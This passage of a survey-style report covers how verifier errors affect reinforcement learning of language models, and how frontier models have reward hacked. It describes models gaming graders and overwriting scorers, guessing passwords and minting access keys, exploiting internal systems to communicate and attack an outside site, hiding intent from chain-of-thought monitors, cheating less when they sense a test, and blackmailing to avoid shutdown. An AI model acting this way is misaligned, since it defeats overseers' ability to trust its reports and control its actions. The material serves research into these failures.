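How a verifier's errors affect training depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the responses that the verifier gets wrong. The audited error rate alone doesn't predict the effect. A verifier that is wrong 40% of the time can still train a good policy, and an error that is rare at first can ruin one.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that its chance of accepting a response depends only on whether the response is correct. If ρ+ is the false positive rate and ρ− the false negative rate, wrong responses earn an average reward of ρ+ and correct ones an average of 1 − ρ−. The gap between these averages is

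J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

which is 1 for a perfect verifier. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, correct responses average 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so J = 0.6.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a verifier's errors affect GRPO. GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. If half of the responses are correct, the verifier above accepts 40% of all responses, σ is about 0.49 and the difference is 1.22. With a perfect verifier the difference would be 2, so training still pushes toward correct answers, but only about 61% as strongly.

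A policy can therefore learn from a verifier that often rewards wrong answers. The evaluator in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, has J = 0.4. Although 45% of the answers it rewarded were wrong, the average advantage was +0.51 for a correct answer and −0.34 for a wrong one, because the evaluator rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones.

At J = 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, so its rewards don't push the policy toward either. Below 0, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, and training makes them more common.

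To test these predictions, Rad's team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed some of the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
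| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. According to the formula, this may be because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Most of this model's answers were wrong, so a verifier that accepted 70% of the wrong ones produced a much wider spread than one that only rejected some correct ones. Late in training, when most answers are correct, the theory predicts the opposite, with false negatives slowing progress.

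The theory also predicts that any verifier with J above 0 eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy, as long as the policy sometimes solves the problem at the start. Noise would then only slow training. The noisy runs were still below the clean one when they ended at 1,410 steps, so they neither confirm nor refute this. The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that with such a penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

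Some policies tolerate a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics while the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned a reward. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, although J was only 0.2. With all the rewards correct, it reached 75.9%. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

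El Mansouri's team found a similar contrast. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, Qwen3-4B scored 27 points lower than it did with clean rewards, while Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.2 points lower. J gives the direction in which the reward pushes training, but not how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

The distribution of errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula may explain the difference. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves all the advantages at zero, but reversing just one gives that correct answer an advantage of −3.87.

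### Gains from random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This seems to contradict the formula, under which a model should learn nothing from a reward assigned by coin toss (J = 0). Gupta and Joshi compare three explanations.

Shao's team points to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do, so random rewards would strengthen this model's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help.

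Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A group led by Peter Chen calculates that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and reports some gains in models outside the Qwen family. The group attributes the differences between models to how strong each one is to begin with.

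The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so none of them is conclusive. The gains were much smaller or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition, which is newer than the model. That fits contamination best, though a habit that helps on one benchmark could also fail to help on another. Either way, a rise on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward was accurate. A developer can check by repeating the training with random rewards and comparing the results.

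### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give the policy nothing to learn, because no way of writing makes them more likely, but real verifiers usually err in patterns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the correct answer. The researchers added one type of error at a time to this perfect verifier and trained two models, both starting at about 20% accuracy, for 500 steps each.

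| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
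| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy learned to open every response with that word and then usually worked through the sum properly. But once every response in a group earned a 1, all the advantages were zero and the policy stopped improving. With "python", instead of a normal solution, the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, which it gave as its answer. The sum above comes to 79.637, but one such response gave about −33.05. The reward strengthened a way of answering that rarely produces a correct answer when the model can't run code.

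To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira's team averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to the untrained model's responses containing each trigger. They call this average the trigger's conditional advantage. It is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than others. They then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, as the policy kept repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89%. Correct answers without that phrase also earned rewards, and the phrase faded before the policy learned to rely on it.

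The effect on training therefore depends on what the policy tends to write as much as on the verifier's flaws. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

Making the error less reliable also helped. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A policy that solves 86% of the sums gets more reward by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time. This can't be the full explanation, since the policy solved only about 20% at the start, when the trick would have brought more reward.

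Patterned false negatives did much less damage, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. The policy can't avoid the errors if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, because no answer there earns a reward to learn from.

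Some AI judges have flaws much like the "python" rule. Gupta and Joshi report tests by Yulai Zhao and colleagues in which the whole response was a single symbol or a stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. In a training run with a judge of this kind, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. The Qwen step scorer in the experiments by Tiwari's team had a similar weakness.

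Some patterned errors depend on the question rather than on how the policy writes, so the policy can't easily exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that incomplete tests for short programming problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps. Zhu and Kang put the model's own mistakes into the answer keys. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong.

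### Error rates that change during training

A false positive rate is an average over the wrong responses that a policy currently writes, so it can change even if the verifier doesn't. If 5 of 100 wrong responses contain a trigger that makes the verifier accept them, the rate is 5%, and it rises to 100% once they all contain it. When Egashira's verifier accepted numbers close to the correct one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

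A low verifier error rate at the start of training can therefore be misleading. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, such as only those that were too high. This halved the range of wrong numbers it accepted and lowered the initial error rate, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo. The policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate, because the verifier's errors no longer roughly balanced out as they had when it accepted near misses on both sides.

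J can change sign in the same way. If ρ− stays at 0.3 while ρ+ rises from 0.1 to 0.8, J falls from 0.6 to −0.1, and the verifier's rewards start training the policy toward wrong answers instead of correct ones. Rad and colleagues' equations allow for changing rates, but their experiments kept them fixed.

There is less evidence from realistic verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Yefan Zhou and colleagues on a verifier that judges answers without a key. As the models writing the answers became stronger, its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because stronger models' mistakes are more plausible. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter. These results compare different models, not stages of training. For verifiers that do have an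 answer key, Gupta and Joshi consider it plausible that error rates drift during training, but say this has not been directly measured. They recommend that developers measure both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

### What the training record cannot show

The reward can rise during training without the policy getting better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes when this happens. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q).

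Suppose training raises the acceptance rate, p, from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The fraction of all responses that are correct falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and the fraction that are wrong but accepted rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The developer sees only that acceptance rose by 30 percentage points. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from a higher q outweighs the gain from a higher p.

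Whether the wrong share grows depends on two things. First, each update reinforces accepted wrong responses in proportion to how common they are. Second, the model's parameters are shared, so an update that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted wrong responses more likely than correct ones. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. It can also work in the other direction and hold the wrong share down. If each kind of response had its own parameter, whichever accepted kind was more common would gain on the other. Starting from 0.45 correct and 0.05 wrong, the wrong share would then shrink, so the decline in the example requires leakage.

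The training record alone isn't enough to tell whether the verifier accepted wrong responses. The proof uses two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and writes the same responses. The two records are therefore identical, including every parameter and gradient. Any program that reads only the record must give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

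Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify them, because swapping the correct and wrong labels among accepted responses leaves the record unchanged. For any given response, a program that guesses its label will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings. No adjustment to training is guaranteed to help either, since one that makes wrong responses rarer under one labeling makes correct responses rarer under the other. This applies to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is the same under both labelings.

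The proof assumes that the verifier and the correct labels don't change during training, and that nobody uses outside knowledge about which responses are correct. The last assumption matters most. A person who opens the record and sees the same empty sentence after every problem can tell that the policy isn't solving them, because that person knows what a solution looks like. The theorem shows only that no method can succeed on every task using verdicts alone, so detectors that use knowledge of the task may still work well.

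The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response matters less here than it does for the formula p(1 − q) and the remedy Moya and colleagues propose. Without it, even more worlds would fit the same record, so the developer would be no better off.

### Correcting the policy with audits

That remedy uses audits of accepted responses to supply the missing information. Let g be the change to the model's parameters that raises acceptance fastest, and h the change that most quickly makes accepted wrong responses more common, estimated from the audits. Ordinary training moves along g. Moya and colleagues add a correction:

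correction = −λ (h − (g·h / g·g) g)

The constant λ sets the correction's strength. The part in brackets is h with its component along g removed, so for a small step the correction leaves total acceptance unchanged. Any probability that accepted wrong responses lose therefore goes to accepted correct ones. The guarantee requires that the audits cover all the wrong responses the policy produces, and that the correction is strong enough to overcome the push from the verifier's rewards. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training doesn't have.

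Moya and colleagues therefore tested the method on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to a table of rules, which gave a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but had the correct last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After preliminary training that included copied hints, 30.5% of the model's responses were correct, but the verifier accepted 69.5%. Twenty rounds of GRPO raised acceptance to 99.4% and lowered correctness to 2.2%. With the correction, correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were.

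A simpler version that subtracts h without removing the part along g took longer but eventually did about as well, reaching 98.4% with full auditing. Most of the benefit therefore came from the audits rather than from removing that part.

The number of audits is the main obstacle to using this at scale. Even the runs that used fewer audits needed an average of 72 for 320 responses, or more than one in five. In this experiment, a program did the auditing at no cost and without errors. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, auditing one response in five would take about a million careful checks. Rarer audits can still give the right direction on average, but each estimate becomes noisier, so any single correction may push the wrong way. Karnofsky's audits were for finding out whether a method is failing, which takes far fewer.

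### Adjusting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the average error can be removed with arithmetic. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets about −0.17. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

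This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's average cancels the subtraction of ρ+, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the division by J. El Mansouri's team therefore either skips the division by the standard deviation or divides by an estimate of its error-free value. They measured the error rates of reward models on about 1,500 problems, a fifth of the training set, after deliberately altering the answers to half of them. In the best case, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. Gains on programming problems were at most 1.5 points.

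These gains may not come from removing errors. In the version without the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which gives the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty. A developer could increase that weight without knowing any error rates. Egashira and colleagues describe a related method as effectively a change in the learning rate. In some tests with artificial noise, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on perfect rewards, by 71.0% to 65.7%, which the removal of noise can't explain. El Mansouri's team suggests that the correction also acts as regularization.

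Chance may also explain some of the reported gains. In one comparison, the researchers applied the correction to GRPO in the form that, by their own algebra, has no effect. Accuracy still differed from the uncorrected run by 3.7 points, which is more than several of the reported gains.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) reports a second test, on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their own tasks, labeled the outcomes, and used them to estimate the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. Training with PPO on the corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than training on the judge's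 raw verdicts. PPO doesn't use a group average, so the cancellation in GRPO doesn't arise in the same form.

Corrections of this kind are unlikely to stop a policy from exploiting a trigger. The formula raises or lowers the rewards of all accepted responses together, so a response containing "python" still gets the same reward as a correct one. The estimated error rates also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a policy can exploit. They also report that one of the corrections failed when the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

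### Better verifiers

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is an unreliable guide to how well it will train a policy. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, the verifier xVerify judged answers far more accurately than a standard matcher but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Huang's team found that a judge model fine-tuned for the task was more accurate than a matcher, but the policy learned to fool it, and after about 450 steps the judge's rewards no longer tracked the true ones.

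Large differences in a verifier's accuracy do affect the result. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse, and training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In Plesner's experiments, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verifier with one of 30 billion raised the best reward from 0.70 to 0.87.

Rechecking only the answers that a matcher has rejected takes less compute than rechecking every answer. TinyV does this with a small language model. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. The TinyV paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

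Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks, as Tung-Ling Li and colleagues did with short texts that fooled their judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the eight runs that had collapsed because of false positives no longer did. When the researchers searched again, they found new texts that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. A policy with enough training might find them too.

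### Periodic access to a true check

If an accurate check is too expensive to use at every training step, a developer can use it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their perfect verifier. For flaws that had only stopped the policy from improving, such as the "Certainly" rule, using it at one step in ten brought accuracy close to normal. For the "python" rule, that rate only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect verifier at every second step. Each run produced 128,000 responses, so one step in ten means 12,800 true verdicts and every second step means 64,000.

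In most cases, the policy kept including the trigger but also learned to solve the sum, so the flawed verifier went on accepting everything. Identical rewards cause no update, so the steps scored by the flawed verifier did no further harm, and the policy learned only from the steps scored by the true one. Many training steps then taught the policy nothing, and the flawed verifier's rewards would not have shown this.

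## Rewards gamed in the training of frontier models

The experiments on verifier errors mostly used small models and flaws that the researchers had planted. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) have to find the flaws themselves. Most public evidence about these flaws comes from the developers' own documents and from outsiders who test finished models. Models earn no reward for cheating on these outside tests, but the tests resemble training tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, therefore treats cheating on them as a sign that training rewarded cheating.

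### Cheating on outside tests

In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer and measured how long it took. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so the program seemed correct and almost infinitely fast. On other tasks, o3 changed the comparison so that any answer counted as correct, or replaced the scorer with one that always reported success.

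METR looked for cheating in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, people read the runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. On HCAST, a set of software tasks where no score can exceed 1, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to check.

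o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. METR suggests that this may be because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how much each missed. The monitoring model found four cases of cheating and the search for high scores found three, but both methods found only two of the same cases. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which leaves one case that neither found. This estimate is based on very few cases, and the total would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same subtle ones.

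o3 seemed to know that it was cheating. Asked whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. METR also varied the instructions on another task, with results that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores too, and METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in this way.

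Later models cheated in similar ways. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that had to speed up a training program and moved the computation to a part of the program that the scorer didn't time. Rogero cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one group of tasks. In June, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs from a public benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes copied a known solution. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often.

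### Exploits during training

Developers can also catch cheating while it is earning reward. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on models that earned reward by cheating on programming tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before acting, so the researchers could see them planning to cheat. In the excerpts that Rogero reproduces, models plan to make a checking function always return true, or to report success immediately on the input used by a test. OpenAI later ran a METR classifier on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's queries to o3, and the flagged examples that METR reviewed contained plans to cheat.

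Penalizing such reasoning is risky. Baker's team found that when a chain-of-thought monitor becomes part of the reward, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. METR therefore suggests using monitors to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, without penalizing the model.

A policy can exploit a reward model through something as trivial as word choice. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, but the reward model also happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the policy learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of the policy's replies to train later models, which learned to do the same.

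A far more serious case came to light in July 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed. The company closed the loopholes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero concludes that training had reinforced the search for exploits. That is plausible, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show how much reward the exploits earned.

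OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested more directly what training had taught o3. They made the model believe that what the grader would reward conflicted with what its users and developers wanted. o3 strongly favored what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on. This resembles the policy that Cotra described in 2022, which gives evaluators whatever they reward.

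### Rates in Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports how often classifiers flagged three kinds of misbehavior in samples of training episodes (attempts at a task). For rewarded cheating, the classifier identified episodes where the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, then determined whether the attempt had earned reward.

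| Share of training episodes with | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier models since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cheating, coding tasks | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| A final report that contradicts what the model did, shared tasks | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
| Use of or search for forbidden credentials, older tasks | None found | Below 0.01% |

In a training run with as many responses as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a rate of 0.06% would mean about 3,200 rewards for cheating, and 0.44% would mean about 23,000. Attempts to cheat were much more common. The classifier flagged 20% to 28% of episodes on tasks that recent models had in common, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Most of these attempts presumably failed or earned nothing, but dividing the rate of rewarded cheating by the rate of attempts would not give a success rate, because the two rates cover different groups of tasks.

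Rewarded cheating by Mythos 5.1 stayed roughly level during training, whereas in the experiments with planted flaws, a policy could come to use an exploit almost every time. No single exploit may have worked on enough tasks to spread, or the classifier may have missed the newest forms of cheating.

The coding figures are also a poor guide to other kinds of task. Some training tasks required the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface, and a small fraction of these began at a login screen without giving the model a password. The model could therefore earn reward by guessing common passwords, and in extreme cases it created new access keys for itself. People at Anthropic noticed this fairly early in the run by reading episodes.

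Anthropic then built a test from computer environments that did not have this fault during training. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess a password in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts. In a separate test of other exploits, such as searching for answer files, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks. The password test is weak evidence that this training run caused the guessing, because the older models guessed just as consistently.

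An audit of all of Anthropic's computer-use environments found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it easy. Anthropic removed these from future runs until it could improve them. It had tested new environments for loopholes before using them, but the older, less capable models it tested with missed some exploits. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests. Giving a weaker model much more computing time, along with suitable prompts and tools, helped it find more of the exploits that stronger models later found. Anthropic later said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

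### Cheating that the counts miss

All these rates count only what a person or program recognized as cheating, and a search can miss cases. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Staff found that set while gathering material to share with METR. A much wider search, which started from 481 million transcripts and included training episodes, found no others as severe.

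Subtle cheating can also look like an error by the grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, on tasks designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. In the cases that the grader marked as cheating, the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what its solutions did, and these cases looked at first like false alarms.

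On one task, peralice added a sentence telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a model that rarely cheats in a recognizable test could cheat much more often elsewhere.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company says very little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. OpenAI also acknowledges that its tests are limited, cautioning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not having observed failures doesn't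 establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

Companies also decide what to disclose. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the September system card with internal discussions. The model rated the draft accurate but flagged that it omitted two related observations by outside testers. Anthropic replied that it needed the testers' permission to describe the observations and considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. Each developer also chooses its own definitions, tasks and classifiers, so a company with a lower published rate doesn't necessarily have more accurate rewards.

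### How far behavior carries over

Rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks can make it behave badly on others. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published evidence of this. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Subsequent RLHF removed the bad behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual conversations would have missed it.

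The most successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable. The model could still cheat, but cheating no longer went against its instructions, and the other misbehavior spread much less. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research has found gaps in it. The method also leaves the reward as inaccurate as before, since the model still earns it without doing the intended task.

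The study's title places the effect in "production RL", the kind of training that Anthropic uses for its products, and the system card confirms that such training contains exploitable tasks. But the published rates of rewarded cheating in coding are below half a percent, whereas the models in the study had thoroughly learned to cheat. Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1 in internal use and found rare cases of it working around restrictions to finish a user's task, but no sabotage or long-term deception. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model has thoroughly learned to cheat, but gives little idea of how much rewarded cheating is needed to produce the effect.

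Good behavior may not spread as readily as bad behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which earlier models had done in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations, but misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations.

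Training on examples less similar to the tests worked better. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also had the best overall score in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate on the tests was 19%.

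Most of these experiments used imitation, though Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects when the rewards were right. Karnofsky warned in 2022 that even accurate rewards might not determine behavior in unfamiliar situations, and the results with test-like examples support this. Kutasov's team also trained models on documents describing Anthropic's written principles. These models answered differently when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believes, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. To prevent this, they say, developers still need to make the rewards consistent with the principles they want the model to follow.

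## Rewards that wait for the outcome

Some developers train models to forecast events that are already settled, such as past elections, using only information from before a chosen date. They do this because a model can't change a settled outcome, though it can rewrite a test or mislead a judge.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, give the typical example of asking a model whether the Trump administration would officially suspend or end its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. The model reasons about articles published by January 15 and then gives a number between 0 and 1. A separate system, the resolver, uses later news to record a 1 if the administration officially suspended or ended the tariffs in time and a 0 if it didn't. The reward depends only on the model's number and this record, so eloquent reasoning doesn't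 raise it.

The outcome is always yes or no, but the evidence rarely justifies certainty. The reward therefore has to favor a prediction of 70% when the evidence supports 70%.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, so the training reward is −(p − y)². Suppose the true chance of the event, given the evidence, is q. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the average penalty is

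q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast doesn't affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating the true chance gives the best average score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

This table shows the averages when the true chance is 70%. The last column uses the distance between p and y instead of its square.

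| Stated probability | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Average Brier penalty | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best answer is 70% under the Brier score but 100% under the plain distance, so a policy trained on the plain distance would learn to exaggerate.

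The score also rewards finding better evidence. Suppose half of the events in some category have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 50% every time, for an average penalty of 0.25, while one who can tell them apart should say 90% or 10%, for an average penalty of 0.09.

Another strictly proper rule, the log score, gives a reward of ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 90% to 99% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% would receive an infinite penalty, so developers usually cap the probabilities.

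### What training on outcomes has achieved

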